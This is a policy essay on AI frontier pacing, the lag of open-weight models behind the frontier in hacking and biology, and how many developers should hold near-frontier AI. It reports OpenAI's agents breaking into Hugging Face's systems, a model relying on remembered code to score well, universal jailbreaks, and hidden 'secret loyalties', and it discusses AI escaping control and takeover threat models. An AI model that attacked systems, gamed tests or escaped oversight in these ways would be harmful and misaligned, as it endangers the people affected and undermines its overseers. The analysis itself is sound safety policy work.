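The formula assumes that the outsider keeps its speed when the leaders slow down, but a follower that depends on copying can't. If it could manage only half the frontier's old speed by itself, a six-month lead would let the leaders stop completely for 12 months or work at half speed indefinitely.

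In that case, *America First* suggests, American developers would not need a treaty with China. The essay calls this speculation and proposes to test it by measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from the public capabilities of American models.

A slowdown would test the argument more directly. The argument would fail if American developers stopped releasing better models and Chinese models kept improving at their old pace, even after Chinese developers had time to copy everything already public. It would also fail if a Chinese model clearly outperformed every public American model on private tests.

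Anthropic put general releases of new frontier models on hold in November. This doesn't test whether followers would slow down without new frontier models to copy, because they could still copy Google's. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

*America First* also suggests that American developers could preserve their lead by delaying releases while continuing to advance internally. That might slow followers, but it would do little about Amodei's main concern, because AI can speed up research inside a company before anyone outside has used it.

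### What people agreed to in 2026

Since July, employees, companies and governments have taken several steps towards coordination:

| Step | What it does | How binding it is | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI | Not binding | Companies and governments |
| Evaluator pledges, September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access to independent evaluators | Voluntary | All other developers |
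| US–China dialogue, September | Sets up talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No limits on development | Individual developers |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | Amazon, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Delays the use of new models in research on more capable ones | Voluntary | All other developers |

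The letter started with 1,134 signatures from employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) notes that it is carefully worded. The signatories say only that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier, and they ask Washington to support an international effort to develop them, but they do not call for a pause.

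Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An AI company that ignores its evaluators may suffer bad publicity, but the pledges carry no legal penalty.

The White House accord has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Several signatories publish open-weight models, but the developers of the best open models, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, did not sign.

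InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers had no such rule, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The actual delay should be shorter because other research could continue during the wait.

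OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the proposal suggests flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become. Developers therefore still have to agree on what to limit before they can agree on the limit.

Amodei now says that only a law can ensure wide compliance, UA.News reports. A law would cover American developers that won't comply voluntarily, but critics object that it would also protect the companies that helped design it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply. If so, the law would make agreement easier partly by reducing the number of developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter rule, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to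 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### China's response

No American law or voluntary accord binds developers in China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state outlet Global Times described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Chinese officials have some reason to read Amodei's essay that way, because it combines an offer to cooperate with a call to keep export controls.

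Beijing has still agreed to talk. Axios reported that the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced the incident channel and what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. Bloomberg Businessweek wrote that neither government seemed willing to slow down. Chinese developers' views are unclear, since none of the Chinese or American AI companies in Businessweek's article commented for it.

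The incident channel could matter more than it appears to, judging by a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that The New Indian Express describes. The model has two competitors and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei expects China to do the last of these. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that losing control of AI would harm it more than it had thought. Cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Detailed reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack could change the follower's belief, if each government trusts what the other sends.

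## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach everyone?

An agreement to slow the frontier would do little about abilities that leading models already have, because followers could still reach them. For many kinds of misuse, those existing abilities are the problem. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model that can do it, and it hardly matters whether a better one exists. The danger begins when a model that anyone can get crosses a threshold of capability, so the time followers take to catch up is a better guide to the danger than the gap in scores.

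Lyptus Research measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human. It estimates that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are also about 5.7 months behind (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best models can, and each new ability reaches the public almost six months after it first appears.

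### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited time to prepare for what people know attackers will soon be able to do with AI.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can try to limit who trains frontier models because training them takes enormous numbers of chips. But reproducing an existing capability gets cheaper every year. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later.

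She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, authorities could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them only because weapons depend on a scarce material.

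Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to strengthen defences. They could help power companies and hospitals improve their security against hacking, encourage the development of defensive tools that use the best models, and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, developing vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

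Her account implies a simple sum:

buffer = f + L + d

Defenders have f + L + d to prepare for a dangerous capability, where f is how far in advance they foresee the first model that has it, L is how long the best open-weight developer takes to match that model, and d is any extra time that developer withholds the weights. If f is three months, L is six months and d is two weeks, defenders have nine and a half months. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers would be two and a half months late. Forecasting the capability a month earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying the release by a month, and it doesn't require the open-weight developer's cooperation.

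A crowded field shortens the buffer because one release is enough to end it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Suppose each follower independently has a 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model within six months. The chance that at least one does is then 51% with two followers and 88% with six.

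The buffer can also end without a new release. Toner warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Sometimes letting a model use more tokens is enough. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

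AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to specialist with over ten years' experience. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

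CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. But the newest American models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI estimated it was about four months behind the American frontier. A month later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the same model, based on Epoch AI's cyber index.

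| Source | Open model | What the estimate uses | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | A set of cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

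The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ because the model is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own scores, which put the model slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but well behind both at exploiting them. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploitation, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. But CAISI has also used exploitation tests, so this is only a partial explanation.

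Even a large jump at the frontier may not buy much time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview's limited release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56.

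Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restrictions on Chinese developers, but it says its findings broadly match CAISI's. The near-tie is on only one benchmark, where scores depend on the set-up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on about half of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

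Defenders should probably plan for a lag of about four months. If the true lag is seven months, they will have finished early, which does far less harm than finishing late.

### Why long attacks give a longer lag

Small differences in skill compound over many steps. A model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish a 32-step attack 72% of the time, while one that completes each step 95% of the time would finish only 19% of the time.

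As in the METR example, this widens the gap in scores without lengthening the lag. If the lag really is longer for long attacks, open models must be weaker at something those attacks require, such as sticking to a plan or recovering from a mistake. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of the work.

The difference may also be partly noise. AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The difference between four and seven months is only the time between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

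Remembering training data can inflate a model's scores on short tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so it is unclear how much this distorts the measured lag between open and closed models.

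Irregular also ran 13 long attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. If K3's true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time. But the simulated network had no defenders, raised no alarms and was built with a way through. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner.

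### Biology

Researchers know much less about how far behind open models are in biology. When CAISI asked models sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. Other Chinese models answered even more. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions but not how useful its answers would be.

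Answering questions is also different from doing laboratory work. A randomized trial published in February 2026 gave some novices AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. It found no significant difference in how many completed the full set of laboratory tasks, though it could not rule out a modest benefit. No similar trial has tested models from 2026.

Open models have probably reached the level of the models in that trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about the models anyone could download by mid-2026, provided open models are not unusually strong in biology. It provides little evidence about newer closed models, which open models may match within months.

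Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because developers could clearly see that ability coming. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If a new trial found a large benefit from the best closed models, part of the buffer would already have passed, because the trial takes months.

### From published weights to ordinary computers

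A model whose weights are published can still be too large for most people's computers. GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, and Cornelißen calls the hardware requirement brutal. Companies and well-funded criminal groups can buy or rent suitable machines, so the requirement mainly keeps out individuals.

That barrier doesn't last long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A new ability might therefore reach organisations with good hardware in four to seven months and hobbyists a few months later. The ability to carry out long attacks could take longer to spread, because small models may do worse on them than on the benchmarks Epoch AI used.

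Running costs are a weaker barrier. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far.

### What developers can do before release

A developer has to take most precautions before it releases a model's weights. After that, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies or see who is using them.

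Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, selected security partners tested the model during that time. OpenAI and Anthropic instead have a lasting requirement that organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking.

A two-week delay adds only 7–12% to a lag of four to seven months. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but the developer would lose users to rivals, and the delay would achieve nothing if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

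A developer can use the buffer to give some organisations early access to a model. Organisations that Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But the developer chooses who gets a head start, and smaller organisations may have to wait.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Software companies therefore have to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

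Restricting closed models can still delay the spread of new abilities by a few months, though some people think it has become pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. That is true of abilities open models already have. For new ones, the delay is only worth the inconvenience if defenders use it.

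Developers can also filter dangerous material out of their training data so that the model never learns it. This protects better than training a model to refuse, because less dangerous knowledge remains if someone removes the safeguards. Filtering is probably more practical in biology, where some of the most dangerous knowledge is specialised, than in hacking, which draws on general programming skill. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's hacking ability as emergent, which suggests that it came partly from broader improvements. But a model that knows less about viruses is also less useful to people who develop vaccines.

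The strictest option is to withhold the weights of models with the most dangerous abilities. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Developers and governments would first have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its weights are withheld. A low threshold would keep useful models from researchers and companies, while a high one might take effect only after dangerous abilities had already spread.

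### Testing rules that leave out open models

The White House has a voluntary framework for checking certain closed models for cyber risks before release. Open models are harder to control, but The Next Web reports that the framework does not yet cover them. Anthropic wants governments to test any sufficiently capable model, including GLM-5.3's successors.

The US government can't force a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing before release. Testers can download the weights afterwards, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone else can too.

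Kimi K3 was an exception, because Moonshot offered it as an online service before publishing its weights. AISI and CAISI tested K3 during that interval and published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. They could run only some of their usual tests and had no power to stop the release, but defenders learned roughly what K3 could do before anyone could download it. If developers waited a month or two after launching the online service before publishing the weights, testers could do much more, with little effect on customers who only want the service.

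### The defence of openness

Restricting open models also takes tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities.

AISI lists further benefits of open models that a closed service can't easily match. A hospital or government office can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its own work, and the developer can't later change the model or take it away. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

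Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than their targets. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Toner accepts that trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands forever would be oppressive and ineffective, but she criticises defenders of openness who offer nothing beyond that argument. If controls can't keep such models from spreading, hospitals and power companies need help before the models arrive.

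## Is it safer for many developers or few to hold near-frontier AI?

Any developer with near-frontier AI could lose control of a model or publish one that helps criminals. The developer could also find a rival's mistakes, supply defenders with tools, or stop a rival from becoming too powerful. More developers could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending partly on whether safety is determined by the efforts of the most careless developer, the best one, or all of them combined.

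Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes three ways that separate efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Under the summation rule, the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only what the smallest effort provides, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's walls. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total effort. If its height varies, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

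The table shows the average result under each rule, assuming each developer's level of care is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Developers | Weakest link | Best shot | Summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 7.5 |

People also behave differently under each rule. Hirshleifer finds that people come closer to providing enough under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort decides the result, so nobody can leave the work to others. But Varian shows that whoever gains least from safety, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone. Under the best-shot rule, each developer can wait for another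 to do the work, so fifteen developers may produce less safety research than the table suggests.

### Which rule fits which threat

The weakest-link rule describes access to dangerous tools well, because a criminal can choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards, and stricter safeguards on other models do little to prevent that. The Next Web reports that when the safety group SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

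Defence against misuse only partly fits the best-shot rule. One excellent program for finding software flaws can help everyone who runs it. But each hospital still has to install its own fixes, and one unpatched computer may let an attacker into the whole network.

An uncontrolled AI system is harder to classify. If it could do irreversible damage before anyone reacted, the least careful developer would determine everyone's safety. But if one developer found a reliable way to control advanced AI and the others adopted it, the best safety team would matter most.

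A third threat is that one developer, or a government that controls one, uses AI to seize power. Protection then depends on the combined strength of everyone else, which is closest to the summation rule. Extra developers can help even if none is especially careful, as long as they would resist.

### The weakest-link argument

The case for fewer developers is simplest for an uncontrolled system. If each of N developers has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is:

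1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 1%, the risk is about 3% a year with three developers and 14% with fifteen. Over ten years, it is 26% with three and 78% with fifteen.

This argument assumes that any developer can cause the catastrophe alone, that developers' failures are independent, and that newcomers are about as dangerous as existing developers. It also assumes that nobody can contain a failure once it starts, and that removing some developers doesn't make the others more dangerous.

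The next table keeps the first and last premises and changes the rest one at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly risk with 3 developers | Yearly risk with 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1% each | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The 12 newcomers have a risk of 0.1% each | 3.0% | 4.1% |
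| The 12 newcomers have a risk of 3% each | 3.0% | 33% |
| Defenders contain 80% of failures | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Shared flaws make it more likely that all developers fail at once, though less likely that any fail at all. If three developers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and their risks are independent, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw, that chance rises to about one in 200.

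Newcomers could be safer than the leaders because their models are usually weaker and may not yet be able to cause a catastrophe. But they could also be more dangerous because their safeguards may be weaker too, as in SaferAI's test.

The premise about containment is the most disputed. In the LessWrong discussion *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter argues that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, because people die easily and can't be brought back. Threats against a few people might also be enough to gain control, and engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. On this view, a well-behaved AI that arrives three months before a hostile one doesn't help much. Another participant worries more about a single misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems.

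Removing developers might also change the behaviour of those that remain. If one project replaces three independent developers with a 1% risk each, the world is safer only if the new project's risk is below about 3%. The project would have fewer rivals to race, but with all three developers' chips it might build dangerous systems sooner.

### When one mistaken judgement is enough

Developers can cause harm even if all of them want to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If the action is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value is most likely to take it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, because he believed that a few could do little harm, and rabbits went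 on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In their model, each member's estimate is the action's true value V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given member wrongly approves of a harmful action is:

p = 1 − F(−V)

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly approving. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 40% with three members, 50% with four and 93% with fifteen.

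Publishing an AI model's weights fits this pattern, because one release is enough to make them available and nobody can reverse it. The theoretical model behind the pattern may understate the danger, since it assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A smaller error of judgement could lead a company to publish if it gains users by doing so.

Careful members can avoid most of the problem without talking to one another. Each should consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and require a higher estimated value before acting. In one of the paper's examples, each of four members should raise its threshold for acting from 0 to 1. This cuts the chance that at least one member acts from 50% to 9% when the action's true value is −1, and the chance is still 94% when the true value is +1.

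*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to applying the unilateralist's curse to all agents, however rational they are. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without society's consent. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their rule of conformity.

The curse can also prevent good actions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any member of a group can block a plan that needs everyone's cooperation, such as an agreement to slow down. A crowded field could therefore produce more reckless releases and more failed agreements.

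### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long, and somebody would eventually use it.

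Bostrom's hypothesis is that further progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

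The risk that someone will use AI for mass murder depends more on the number of users than on the number of developers. Suppose one person in a million would use it that way. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one would do so is 0.1%. If a million have access, the chance is 63%. Limiting near-frontier AI to three developers would therefore achieve little if one of them published its model weights, while even fifteen developers might be manageable if they all kept their weights private.

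Bostrom writes that a general ability to prevent such disasters would require far more preventive policing and global governance. The same powers could help someone impose a dictatorship, so protecting against misuse could increase the risk of a seizure of power.

Governments may not be able to choose how many developers have each ability. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities with a ceiling to spread to many people, while those without one stay with a few wealthy organisations. If the ability to carry out a known kind of attack has a ceiling but the ability to outcompete everyone else does not, the world could face misuse by many people and domination by a few organisations at the same time.

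### The case for many developers

If only one organisation has advanced AI, everyone depends on its judgement and security. A single flaw, theft or corrupt leader could affect all the advanced AI in use. Having several developers reduces this risk if they can notice one another's failures, are strong enough to act, and don't all fail in the same way.

Rivals have the skill and the motive to look for faults in each other's models. Anthropic, for example, tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and published the results. An independent expert might also find a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve its developer or some small group. But outside checks don't always require a rival. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour.

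Several developers can also try different safety methods. If five developers each had an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%. Outside researchers can add to this work by studying open-weight models directly, without a developer's permission.

If one developer finds a way to make AI safe, that protects everyone only if the other developers use it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a developer could share its solution or show that standard training produces AI that seeks power. The commenter who fears extra developers replies that companies are reluctant to give competitors valuable methods. Evidence of danger may spread more easily than a solution, because a developer can publish it without revealing how to build a better product.

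Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best-known case of an open model helping a defender. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it first tried frontier models through commercial services. Its analysts had to submit large amounts of real attack code, which the services' safeguards blocked because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the company didn't have to send stolen passwords or other attack data to an outside service.

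Hugging Face's Clem Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. OpenAI soon gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted users. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted developers to extend this kind of controlled access instead of removing safeguards.

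Trusted access could have met the same need if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. But relying on one supplier is a problem when that supplier's own agents are the attackers, as OpenAI's were. The incident is therefore a good argument for having a second supplier, but a weaker one for giving everyone unrestricted models. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the Trump administration was then considering a ban on open-source models, which could have removed this alternative.

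Defenders with the same tools as attackers may still be at a disadvantage if, as SaferAI's Papadatos argues, attackers adapt faster. Hugging Face had engineers who could install a large model during an emergency, but many hospitals don't. Closed models aren't completely secure either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting around safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix it for all users at once.

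### Are developers that copy one another diverse?

A second developer is a poor backup if its model fails for the same reasons as the first developer's. Developers use one another's published methods, and Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. If Claude had a flaw that tests missed, models trained on those answers might pick it up too.

A model copied from another can still differ in its safeguards, and this kind of diversity increases the risk of misuse. Anthropic has accused Z.ai of distilling Claude, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had far weaker safeguards in SaferAI's tests.

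Copying also changes the probability calculation. If fifteen developers shared every flaw, their combined yearly risk would be 1%, the same as for one developer, but none of them could provide a sound system to contain the failure. So anyone who cites copying to dismiss the danger of extra developers can't also count all of those developers as backups.

Researchers could test this by putting several developers' models in the same situations and counting how often they misbehave together. If two models each misbehave in 10% of situations, and do so independently, both would misbehave in about 1%. If both misbehaved in 8%, the second model would provide little extra protection. Some situations are difficult for every model, so researchers would also need to compare copied models with models built more independently.

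Companies with similar models still have different owners, and Moonshot doesn't take orders from Anthropic even if its models learned from Claude. Copying therefore weakens the diversity argument less when the threat is a seizure of power than when it is an uncontrolled AI system. But if a leader stops releasing models, a follower that depends on their outputs may not stay strong enough to resist. A company that builds on another's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi, could also inherit a secret loyalty that the original developer built into them.

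### One western project

Some people want the United States and its allies to put all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, into a single project. This would mean merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, examines what centralising would change.

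A single project would end competition between western developers, although teams inside it might still compete. By pooling their compute, it might increase the lead over China and leave more time for safety later. It would also have fewer systems to secure and more government help in securing them.

Each of these benefits might not materialize. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause it. A very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

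Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate developer, closer ties to the US government, and fewer outsiders able to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, which would leave the rest of the world weaker. Good rules could reduce these dangers, but Forethought thinks a powerful project could abandon rules more easily than it could escape competition.

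Forethought is very unsure whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but guesses that the danger of concentrated power makes it bad overall. It would reconsider if adequate security were possible only with a single project, if governments couldn't regulate the race between western companies, or if someone designed convincing limits on a single project's power.

Commenters challenged the note's treatment of theft. One supposed that a thief had a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects and only a 33% chance against each, the chance of at least one successful theft would be 70%. Someone who appears to be an author answered that the US government could probably provide strong security for two to five projects. A later commenter, apparently an author, wrote that two projects are probably better than one, but also better than six.

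The note considers only western development, and this limitation matters more now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta merged while Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba continued separately, and each developer carried an independent 1% yearly risk, the total yearly risk would fall from 6.8% to 3.9%, but criminals would still have the Chinese models.

A global project could cover those developers too. In January 2026 Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, unfinished work on governments developing AGI together. Such a project might end the race between the United States and China, which neither country can stop by regulating its own companies. But participants in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the two countries would agree, and warned that governments might run secret projects alongside the shared one.

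Forethought also suggests arrangements between one project and unrestricted competition. In one, several developers could continue, but a central body would have to approve training any much more capable model. In another, the leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the export-control example, these sales would limit the leader's advantage to about a year. They would also increase the number of companies from which thieves could steal weights.

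### What each side would have to show

To win the argument about misuse, supporters of fewer developers would have to show that their limits cover whoever publishes the most capable unrestricted model. Merging American companies wouldn't achieve that while Chinese developers publish their models. Supporters of many developers would need evidence that open models reduce successful attacks overall, which one rescue at a technology company doesn't provide. Hospitals and small businesses would have to use these models to fix flaws faster than criminals exploit them.

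If the concern is an AI system escaping human control, the case for having few developers depends on showing that one failure could overwhelm everyone else's defences and that the remaining developers would be safer than the larger group. The case for many depends on showing that their models fail in different ways and that developers can contain a rival's runaway system in realistic tests. If the evidence supports neither case, minimum standards may do more for safety than changing the number of developers. Varian finds that when safety depends on the least careful party, making people pay for every failure doesn't generally produce enough care, so courts have to set a standard and penalise those that fall below it.

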